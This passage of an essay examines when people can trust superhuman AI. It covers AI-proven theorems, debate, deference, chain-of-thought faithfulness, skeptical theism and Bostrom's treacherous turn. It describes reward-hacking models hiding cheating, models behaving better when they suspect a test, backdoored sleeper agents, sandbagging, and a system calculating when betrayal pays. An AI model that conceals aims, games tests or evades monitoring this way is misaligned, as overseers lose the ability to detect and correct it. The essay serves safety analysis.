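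Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. A result with a sound Lean proof is true no matter how many other problems the model failed at. But for the remaining results, it would help to know how often the model produced a confident argument that turned out to be wrong.

Even the formally verified results are hard to learn from. One of them is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it had a Lean certificate, but that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the 372 results. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and described its central construction as "some alien craziness".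 When she asked Astra what one part of the proof claimed, it pieced the answer together from statements all over the paper.

She made the remark after a day with the paper, and she blamed much of the difficulty on terrible writing and irrelevant citations. She also expected to learn from it. Her remark is therefore not evidence that the proof uses concepts no human could acquire.

Outside experts have begun to study some of OpenAI's later results. In October the company announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are in the group examining the disproof. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the group stressed in an open letter that its involvement does not certify the result.

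### Does it matter if nobody understands the proof?

Park argues that it is risky to have results without understanding. In his words, "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." He compares mathematical understanding to clean water, which nobody thinks about until it turns brown. Every automated system eventually fails in some way its designers didn't foresee, and somebody must then be able to trace the fault. If a country stops training mathematicians because machines can prove theorems, it can't quickly train more when it needs them.

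Park's best example is the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form other people could use. They said that human experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve it. Park also describes a small neural network that learned to do modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers worked out its method, which turned addition into rotation around a circle, only because they already knew the relevant mathematics.

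Park is worried about what happens when nobody has read a proof. People have always relied on proofs they don't understand, and an engineer may safely use a theorem for forty years without reading its proof, but somebody else has usually read it. Machines may also take over explaining proofs and tracing faults, which would make human understanding less important than he thinks. He doesn't estimate how much harm losing it would do, and his essay is partly a plea for funding. His argument is strongest for the task that Lean leaves to people, since nobody could have told whether those million lines of code were about Yang–Mills theory without understanding the theory.

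Park wants AI systems to express claims in a form that a machine can check when important decisions depend on them. He accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Many of the claims we would most like to check, such as that a treaty will hold, can't be put into that form.

### Setting two machines against each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate for such claims. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the one that convinces a human judge wins. Suppose you ask whether a 3,000-page contract contains a penalty for leaving early. One system says it doesn't, and the other quotes a clause on page 1,842. You only need to read that page, and the first system can tell you if another clause cancels it.

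The debaters can narrow down a much bigger argument in the same way. If a claim rests on ten others, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The judge sees only one of them, because at each level one debater picks the claim it thinks is false and the other has to defend it. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple steps could get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. They hoped that in real debates it would be harder to lie than to expose a lie.

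That hope fails if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called it obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, so the debater doesn't know which range to look in. If it picks a range at random, it will probably choose one without a factor and lose.

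In this case, the honest debater could explain the test to the judge instead. In other cases it may have no explanation that simple. The judge can't reject every argument with a thousand plausible steps, because many good arguments look like that too. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one system divides the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that the honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. We don't yet know whether real arguments are that stable.

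Experiments with debate have given mixed results:

- Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, against 60% without the debate. Judges that were weaker language models improved from 48% to 76%.
- Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. Debate did better than hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped clearly only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and similar tasks, the results were mixed.
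- Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

The judges in Khan's experiment would have understood the stories if they had been allowed to read them. They lacked information, which a quotation can supply. A judge who lacked the concepts in the disputed step would be like Nagel's nine-year-olds, and could only go by which debater sounded more convincing. Kenton's results suggest that debate helps less when the judge is less able than the debaters, even when the gap is much smaller than that.

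### When should we take its word for it?

If we can't check an answer directly or through a debate, we have to decide whether to defer to the system that gave it. Lange (2025) compares two views in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. According to preemptionism, if a system is more reliable than we are, its answer should replace our own reasons. According to the total-evidence view, which Lange defends, we should add its answer to our own reasons, usually giving it a lot of weight.

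The argument for preemptionism relies on track records. Suppose a system and a doctor both read scans to decide whether patients have a tumour. The system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The system will be right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. So when they disagree, the system is right about 83% of the time, and a doctor who overrules it will usually be wrong.

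But a doctor who adds up all her evidence would reach the same conclusion. The two views come apart only when she has evidence that her past record doesn't reflect, for example if she notices that the scan belongs to another patient. Lange lists four situations in which users should withhold or reconsider deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
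- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, he says, the user should defer. This view is closer to preemptionism than he suggests, but it explains why the doctor should keep thinking about the patient. If she stops, she won't notice the wrong name on the scan. Lange believes few current systems meet his conditions for deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

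With a superintelligence, the last two situations would give us less protection. We would rarely think of something it had missed. The only comparable authority might be another AI system, whose agreement is weak evidence if both make the same mistakes. Two systems that are each wrong on 5% of questions will both be wrong on 0.25% if their errors are independent, but on 5% if they learned from the same data and fail on the same questions. KataGo's training against itself may have hidden its weakness in this way.

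The first situation is therefore the most important. Even a perfect record on thousands of checkable questions is good evidence only about questions of the same kind, and those by definition exclude the ones we can't check.

Training gives us a reason to expect the two kinds to differ. Developers can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics or programming because they can test those answers. For advice about a treaty, they may have to reward whatever raters find convincing. A model trained this way could be excellent at the first task and merely persuasive at the second, without anyone intending to deceive. A model that did intend to deceive could also behave well only where it expected us to check. But much of what makes a model good at mathematics, such as noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow, should be useful elsewhere too.

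We can test this to some extent. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed having non-experts supervise a model on questions that only experts can judge, then asking the experts to evaluate the results. Forecasts allow a similar test because people can check them only after the outcome is known. If a system does well on questions that its users couldn't check at the time, we have more reason to trust its answers to similar questions. Neither method works for questions that nobody will ever be able to check.

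Someone who defers should at least know that they are doing it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that documents written by AI can look coherent even if nobody involved understands them. They propose that people who decide whether to deploy a system should state what they understand themselves, what they are taking on trust, and what they don't understand and whether that gap matters. They have devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them out.

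### Reading what a model writes to itself

Many language models now write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, but this does not necessarily remove the need for deference. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that users often don't see this text. They may see a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". Even the full text is not always faithful to how the model reached its answer.

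In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what determined their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures may no longer be typical, but the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible argument that leaves out what determined its answer.

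A model's written reasoning can still be very informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the first model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

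How much a model reveals also depends on the task. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its text has to include at least some of the real calculation. Using a hint in a multiple-choice question requires no such calculation, so the model can easily leave the hint out. The text also helps only if people can understand it. In 2025, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the model o3 used words like "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways they struggled to interpret.

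Lack and colleagues think that showing people this reasoning can make a system look more authoritative than it is. They mention evidence that people may trust an answer simply because it comes with an explanation, even when the explanation's content is random. They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their answers. Much of their case is conceptual, and they don't claim that written reasoning always makes people defer more.

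Their conclusion also goes too far, because a reason can support an answer without being how the model reached it. If a model says a number isn't prime because 7 divides it, we can do the division, and that check is just as valid if the model got the answer from a hint. A faithful account of the model's reasoning matters more when we want to predict how it will answer the next question.

Developers can train models to give reasons that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that when they rewarded a model only for getting school math problems right, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers then trained the model to write both correct and wrong solutions that would convince a smaller model, so that the smaller model would learn to catch the wrong ones. This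 made the correct solutions easier for people to check too, but the model was less accurate than when it was rewarded only for right answers.

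## If its reasons are hidden from us, is its behaviour still evidence?

Even if we can't check what an agent tells us, we can watch what it does. We often judge people this way. For example, someone who has returned every book she borrowed will probably return the next one. But an agent whose understanding far exceeds ours might have reasons we would never guess, so its behaviour could mislead us. Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether apparent cruelty could be kindness, and writers on AI now argue about whether apparent kindness could be a trick.

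### Suffering that seems pointless

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe asked his readers to imagine a fawn caught in a forest fire. It dies in agony, and nobody is there to see it, so nobody becomes braver or kinder as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out an argument of the kind Rowe built on such cases:

- If God exists, God permits an evil only when permitting it is necessary for some greater good, or to prevent something worse.
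- Permitting some evils, such as the fawn's suffering, is not necessary for either purpose.
- So God does not exist.

The second premise is hard to establish. Rowe argued that however long we think about the fawn, we find no good that required it to suffer, so there probably isn't one. Stephen Wykstra called this a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect usually too small to see.

Skeptical theism is the view that if we can't see a good reason for God to allow an evil, we can't infer that there is none. An atheist can accept it too, because it is only a claim about what the evidence shows. Wykstra's version, from 1984, relies on the rule that failing to see something is a reason to think it isn't there only if we would probably have seen it had it been there. If you look in the fridge and see no milk, you can conclude that there is none. A doctor who drops a needle on the floor, looks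 at it and sees no bacteria can't conclude that it is clean. Wykstra thinks God's reasons are more like the bacteria, because a baby can't understand its parents' plans for it, and God is further beyond us than parents are beyond a baby.

Rowe turned the comparison with parents against Wykstra. Loving parents may put a child through a painful operation for reasons she can't understand, but they don't leave her alone while she suffers. If God had reasons we couldn't see, we would expect God at least to comfort us or to tell us that the reasons exist, but many people suffer without any sign of either. Skeptical theists answer that God may also have an unseen reason for staying silent. This answer is consistent, but it would work whatever God did.

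Rowe also argued by ordinary induction that, because none of the goods we know of would justify God in letting the fawn suffer, probably no good would. This works only if the sample is representative. A gardener who has grown many kinds of hot pepper, none of which flowered in early spring, can reasonably conclude that hot peppers don't, but not if she has grown only habaneros. Michael Bergmann argued in 2001 that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know of, or the connections between them, are representative of all there are, though he doesn't claim that they are unrepresentative. Secular Frontier's *Erik Wielenberg’s argument re sceptical theism defended and developed* (2014) explains that the skeptical theist does not assign any probability, even a middling one, to the premise about pointless evil.

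Defenders of skeptical theism often compare us to a novice watching a grandmaster. The novice knows that the grandmaster wants to win but can't see how a particular move helps, and some moves may look like mistakes. The comparison is fair, but the novice trusts the strange move because he already knows that a grandmaster is playing. If he were judging the player's skill from the moves alone, a series of apparent blunders would count against it. Skeptical theism can therefore protect a belief in God that has other support, but it doesn't provide any support itself.

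### What else would we have to doubt?

If God may have unseen reasons for permitting any evil, we can't easily limit our doubt to God's behaviour. Suppose you find a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding badly. Almost anyone would say you should untie the child and call an ambulance. But for all a skeptical theist knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good, which a rescue would prevent. Scott Sehon concluded in 2010 that skeptical theists should be morally paralysed, with no idea when to allow suffering and when to stop it.

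Some defenders reply that God has commanded us to help people in trouble. David Anderson argues instead that God's standing back might serve a good purpose even if the suffering does not. A parent may let a teenager skip his homework because the teenager will become responsible only if he is free to fail. The bad mark does no good in itself, and the parent would be delighted if a friend persuaded him to do the work. Similarly, God might let us decide whether to untie the child, and hope that we do.

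Daniel Howard-Snyder argues that skeptical theism isn't to blame for the paralysis. If what we ought to do depends on all the consequences of our actions, nobody knows what they ought to do, whether they believe in God or not. If it depends on things we can see, such as a bleeding child, skeptical theists can see them too. This argument is less convincing on its own, because an atheist can assume that the unknown consequences of a rescue are as likely to be good as bad, and ignore them. Someone who believes that every evil serves a greater good can't, because she thinks the unknown consequences favour the suffering. If she also accepts Anderson's answer, she can probably justify calling the ambulance.

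Doubts about whether God tells the truth are harder to answer. Wielenberg (2010) argues in *Sceptical theism and divine lies* that if our failure to see a reason for the fawn's suffering doesn't show that God has none, then our failure to see a reason for God to lie doesn't show that God has none either. Good people sometimes lie for good reasons. In the notes, Wielenberg cites the film *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father in a concentration camp persuades his young son that it is all a game, and a New Testament verse in which God sends people a delusion. The argument matters to any religion that relies on God's word alone for some of what it claims to know, such as that there is an eternal afterlife.

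The same reasoning seems to threaten ordinary knowledge, because God might have an unseen reason to make a young Earth look old. Bergmann replies that we can learn about the world without first proving that nobody is deceiving us, as we do when we trust our eyes. But we can't observe the afterlife, so this reply doesn't help with what revelation tells us about it.

Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson reply to Wielenberg that God would tell the truth, other things being equal. According to Secular Frontier's *Wielenberg’s Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson’s response* (2013), they hold that skeptical theism rules out only judgements about what God would do all things considered. But God would also have saved the fawn, other things being equal. If that doesn't tell us what God would do about the fawn, the claim about truth-telling doesn't tell us whether to believe what God says.

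Segal, in *Sceptical theism and divine truths*, claims that Wielenberg's argument is less plausible than the skeptical theist's argument against Rowe. *Sceptical theism and a lying God* examines both replies and develops two more arguments on Wielenberg's side. A skeptical theist could insist that a perfectly good being never lies, whatever the consequences. That would answer Wielenberg, but Rowe could be just as certain that a perfectly good being never lets a fawn burn to death for no reason we could recognise.

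### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might become powerful enough to decide the future of life on Earth. He thinks it could have almost any goal and would probably want resources we depend on, so he fears it could drive humanity to extinction. An obvious response is to test it in a closed environment, or "box", and release it only after it has behaved well for a long time.

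Bostrom replies that an AI system with bad aims would have a reason to behave well while confined, because good behaviour would get it released. It would reveal its aims only once it was "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual". He calls this change the treacherous turn.

The system might also hide how capable it was by deliberately failing the harder tests. It might even let its programmers shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. If they monitored its internal workings, it could adjust its thinking to look innocent. Bostrom says they might catch it just after it first realises that deception would help, but he adds that it might quickly learn to hide that realisation too.

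Danaher (2015) argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* that Bostrom reasons like a sceptical theist. Rowe infers that an evil is pointless because it seems pointless, and the advocate of testing infers that a machine is benevolent because its behaviour seems benevolent. The sceptical theist and Bostrom both reply that an agent so far beyond us may have plans that we can't see.

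Danaher accepts that the two cases differ. God is supposed to have the greatest possible power and intelligence and to have created everything, while a superintelligence merely has a great deal of power and intelligence. The theist also explains away apparent evil, whereas Bostrom explains away apparent good. Danaher doesn't think these differences affect the analogy.

He also considers whether Bostrom really means that no amount of testing could reassure us. He admits that this is not certain, but gives four reasons for thinking that Bostrom intends something close to it:

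- Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several different proposals for controlling AI.
- He doubts that developers would necessarily take it into account.
- He warns his readers not to interpret it too narrowly.
- He thinks that a threat to all of humanity deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

These reasons show that Bostrom takes the problem very seriously, but not that he thinks tests are worthless. The last reason is about how much is at stake, which doesn't affect how strong the evidence is.

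More importantly, the theist appeals to reasons that we may be unable to understand, whereas the machine's reason for behaving well is easy to understand. Danaher illustrates it with an academic who pretends not to care about a colleague's research so that the colleague will tell him about it, and then steals the ideas. Learner drivers similarly keep to the speed limit while the examiner is in the car. The treacherous turn therefore requires only that an agent hide its goals from us, not that it be beyond us in any other way. Greater intelligence would help it hide them better and for longer, which is why Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument applies to AI systems and not to our friends.

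### Absurd, or even more worrying?

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from the analogy and doesn't choose between them. One is a reductio, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to something absurd. If a machine can hide its intelligence by failing tests, a dangerous one may already exist. Danaher suggests that Google's self-driving car might be waiting until we let it onto the roads, or that IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, might be pretending to be stupider than it is. Danaher argues that if Bostrom's reasoning forces us to take this seriously, we should abandon or revise that reasoning.

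Danaher also compares Bostrom to David Hume, who pointed out that we can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has always risen before. Hume was right in a sense, but we sensibly plan for tomorrow anyway. Perhaps we should treat the treacherous turn the same way and keep relying on the cautious testing that has worked well so far. Danaher complains that an outlandish scenario can have a huge influence on debates about AI risk merely because it is possible.

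The comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, so it gives us no reason to trust one less than another. Bostrom has a specific reason to doubt that a system will keep behaving as it did in a test: it may benefit from passing and then behaving differently. We have no such reason to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. We already make this distinction when we trust a surprise restaurant inspection more than one the chef knew about.

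Danaher's other conclusion is that if Bostrom is right, we have even more reason to worry than he claims. The scenarios may seem outlandish only because we are used to the small range of things that humans can do. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick, who asks how we could understand a machine that is "thinking in dimensions you can't conceive of". If we can't, Danaher argues, we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has made the turn. Pointing to AI's great benefits would not answer this argument, because we could tell whether AI was benefiting us now but not whether the benefits would last.

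He adds that one difference from theism strengthens this conclusion. If God made everything, everything we observe is some evidence of God's intentions, but we would see a superintelligence only in an artificial box. This is true, but developers, unlike theologians, can run the same system a thousand times, change one detail of its situation, and look at what happens inside it.

Warwick's remark also undermines the argument it is meant to support. If we had no idea how a machine would think, we would have no more reason to expect it to betray us than to expect it to do anything else. The case for the treacherous turn depends on reasoning we can follow, namely that an agent with bad aims will do better if it waits. Even if a machine might be treacherous for all we know, we would need some idea of how likely that was to decide what to give up to avoid it.

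In a later summary of the paper for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, Danaher conceded that he had pushed part of his case too far. Kaj Sotala had objected that we could be fairly sure no existing AI project had reached this stage, because we knew a lot about how such systems worked. Danaher still thinks we wouldn't know what to look for when a system did reach it. Sotala's objection was a good one about Watson, whose engineers had designed it to answer quiz questions. It is less reassuring about today's language models, because their developers know how they trained them but know much less about how the resulting models work.

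### What fifty clean tests tell us

In his two conclusions, Danaher treats the evidence from testing as either sound or worthless. We can instead calculate how much it is worth under different assumptions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system conceals bad aims. Suppose also that an honest system passes every test, that a concealer has a chance s of slipping up in each one, and that the tests are independent. If the system passes n tests in a row, the chance that it is a concealer falls to

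0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ / [0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ + 0.9]

If a concealer has a 5% chance of slipping on each test, it will pass 50 tests only about 8% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 of them concealers, we would expect all 900 honest systems and about 8 concealers to pass every test. A system with a perfect record would then have about a 0.85% chance of being a concealer. But if concealers never slip, all 100 pass, and the chance is still 10%.

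| Chance of slipping in each test | Chance of a concealer after 50 passes | Passes needed to bring it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.85% | 47 |
| 1% | 6.3% | 239 |
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 2,397 |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

Anyone convinced by the reductio is in effect assuming that concealers slip fairly often, while anyone convinced by the a fortiori argument is assuming that they almost never do. Neither assumption follows from the idea of a superintelligence. Even if we can't assign any probability to a slip, as a skeptical theist would say, the chance of a concealer would still lie between almost nothing and the 10% we started with, which is no reason for paralysis.

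The starting figure matters too. If we had started with a 50% chance of a concealer, 50 passes at the 5% slip rate would have reduced it to about 7%. Sotala's objection was really about this starting figure. Watson's perfect behaviour was weak evidence, but we already had excellent reasons to think that it wasn't plotting anything.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they may not be. If a concealer can recognise the format of the first test, it will probably recognise the other 49. In the extreme case, a concealer that passes one test will pass them all, so 50 passes are no stronger evidence than one. The chance that the agent is a concealer then falls only from 10% to about 9.5%.

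Concealers may also differ from each other. Suppose half of them slip 5% of the time and half never slip. After 50 passes, most of the concealers that slip would have been caught, and the chance that the system is a concealer is about 5.6%. Further passes can't bring it below 5.3%, because the concealers that never slip pass every test. Timothy Perrine and Wykstra make the same point about suffering. They allow that an apparently pointless evil may count against versions of theism on which God always explains himself. But once we have rejected those versions, more evils of the same kind don't count against the versions on which God's reasons are usually hidden.

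A perfect record can even be slightly suspicious. Suppose honest systems fail 1% of tests by mistake, while concealers are careful enough never to fail. If a system has a 10% chance of being a concealer before testing, passing all 50 tests raises that chance to about 16%. Passing a test is evidence of honesty only if concealers fail it more often than honest systems do.

Even when the tests work well, the remaining risk may be too high. Few people would board a plane with a 0.85% chance of crashing. Danaher suggests that a 5% or 10% risk to humanity's survival may be enough to take seriously, and many people would set the figure much lower. How safe a system must be before we release it is a separate question from how much we can learn from its behaviour.

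### Do AI systems know when we are testing them?

When Danaher wrote his paper, nobody had measured whether AI systems behave differently in tests, but there is now some evidence. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of what they called covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. They trained models to avoid these actions, and the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took them in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

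But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of this than when they weren't, and that this evaluation awareness was a cause of the difference. So the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

The study supports Bostrom on one important point. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its slip rate in tests will be lower than its rate of bad behaviour in use. Its passes also won't be independent, because the same ability to spot a test may explain all of them. However, the study doesn't show that the models had long-term plans, since a model could behave better during a test without having any. The study also shows that the models' slip rate wasn't zero, since the researchers caught them misbehaving and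 could often read that they suspected a test.

Researchers can also train a model to hide bad behaviour and see whether tests expose it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The usual safety training failed to remove this behaviour. If testers had always told the models that it was 2023, they could have run a million tests without seeing the flaws. The experiment shows that a system can have a slip rate of almost zero on one set of tests and behave badly elsewhere. It doesn't measure how often such systems arise when nobody is trying to create them.

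A second experiment at Anthropic, in 2025, was more encouraging. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. One experiment with four teams is too small to give a reliable detection rate, but it suggests that behaviour is most useful when testers can combine it with other kinds of evidence. The model was also much less capable than a superintelligence, which might be better at hiding its aims from all four teams.

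Test results can also affect what a company releases. For example, a developer might shelve a model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

The developer's tests would then have distinguished an unsafe model from safer ones, which would be impossible if every dangerous system concealed its faults perfectly. A failure of this kind is also more informative than a pass, because an honest system and one that hides its faults can both pass, whereas a model that oversteps its instructions in a test is clearly capable of doing so. The failure doesn't prove that the model has bad aims, since an overeager assistant might do the same while trying to be helpful.

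We would learn much less about the models that pass by shelving that model. A net with holes 5 cm wide catches only fish bigger than that, however many small ones are in the sea. Similarly, developers catch the systems that make mistakes, so they can't tell from the failures they know about how many systems have concealed theirs carefully enough to be missed.

If abilities grow gradually, we will plausibly see clumsy attempts at deception before skilful ones, which would give developers time to improve their tests. The clumsiness of current models provides some support for this. But if developers respond to each clumsy attempt by training the model until it passes, they may teach it either to be honest or to avoid getting caught, and they couldn't tell which from the test results alone.

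### Could it be sure that the test was over?

Doubts about hidden reasons might also trouble the superintelligence. Corabi, in *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism*, argues that a superintelligence might get so stuck on sceptical problems, such as whether the outside world exists, that it never destroys us. People can't prove that the world exists either, but psychological quirks let us get on with our lives anyway. Corabi suggests that a machine might lack these quirks, and that its greater intelligence wouldn't help because the problems may have no solution.

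Sceptical doubt seems unlikely to protect us. A chess program can move without first proving that the board exists, and a program that chooses the action with the highest expected score doesn't need to be certain of anything. If a sceptical hypothesis doesn't favour one action over another, the program can ignore it. Developers would also notice if doubts about whether its users were real kept a system from working, and they would train a different one.

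A narrower doubt could have more effect. A system that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers has to decide whether each apparent chance is real or another test. Suppose that a successful betrayal would be worth 1 to it, that getting caught would cost it 9, and that doing nothing would be worth 0. Let q be the probability it gives to being in a test. It will expect to gain from betrayal only if

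(1 − q) × 1 > q × 9

This is true only when q is below 10%. Developers might therefore be able to deter such a system by making tests resemble real use so closely that it could never be more than 90% sure it was free. The figures are invented. The deterrent might fail if the system expected its developers to replace it soon and so had little to lose, or if it found something they couldn't fake, such as the solution to a problem that only the outside world could have supplied. Even if the deterrent worked, it wouldn't change the system's aims, so developers would have to keep the system unsure whether it was being tested for as long as they used it.
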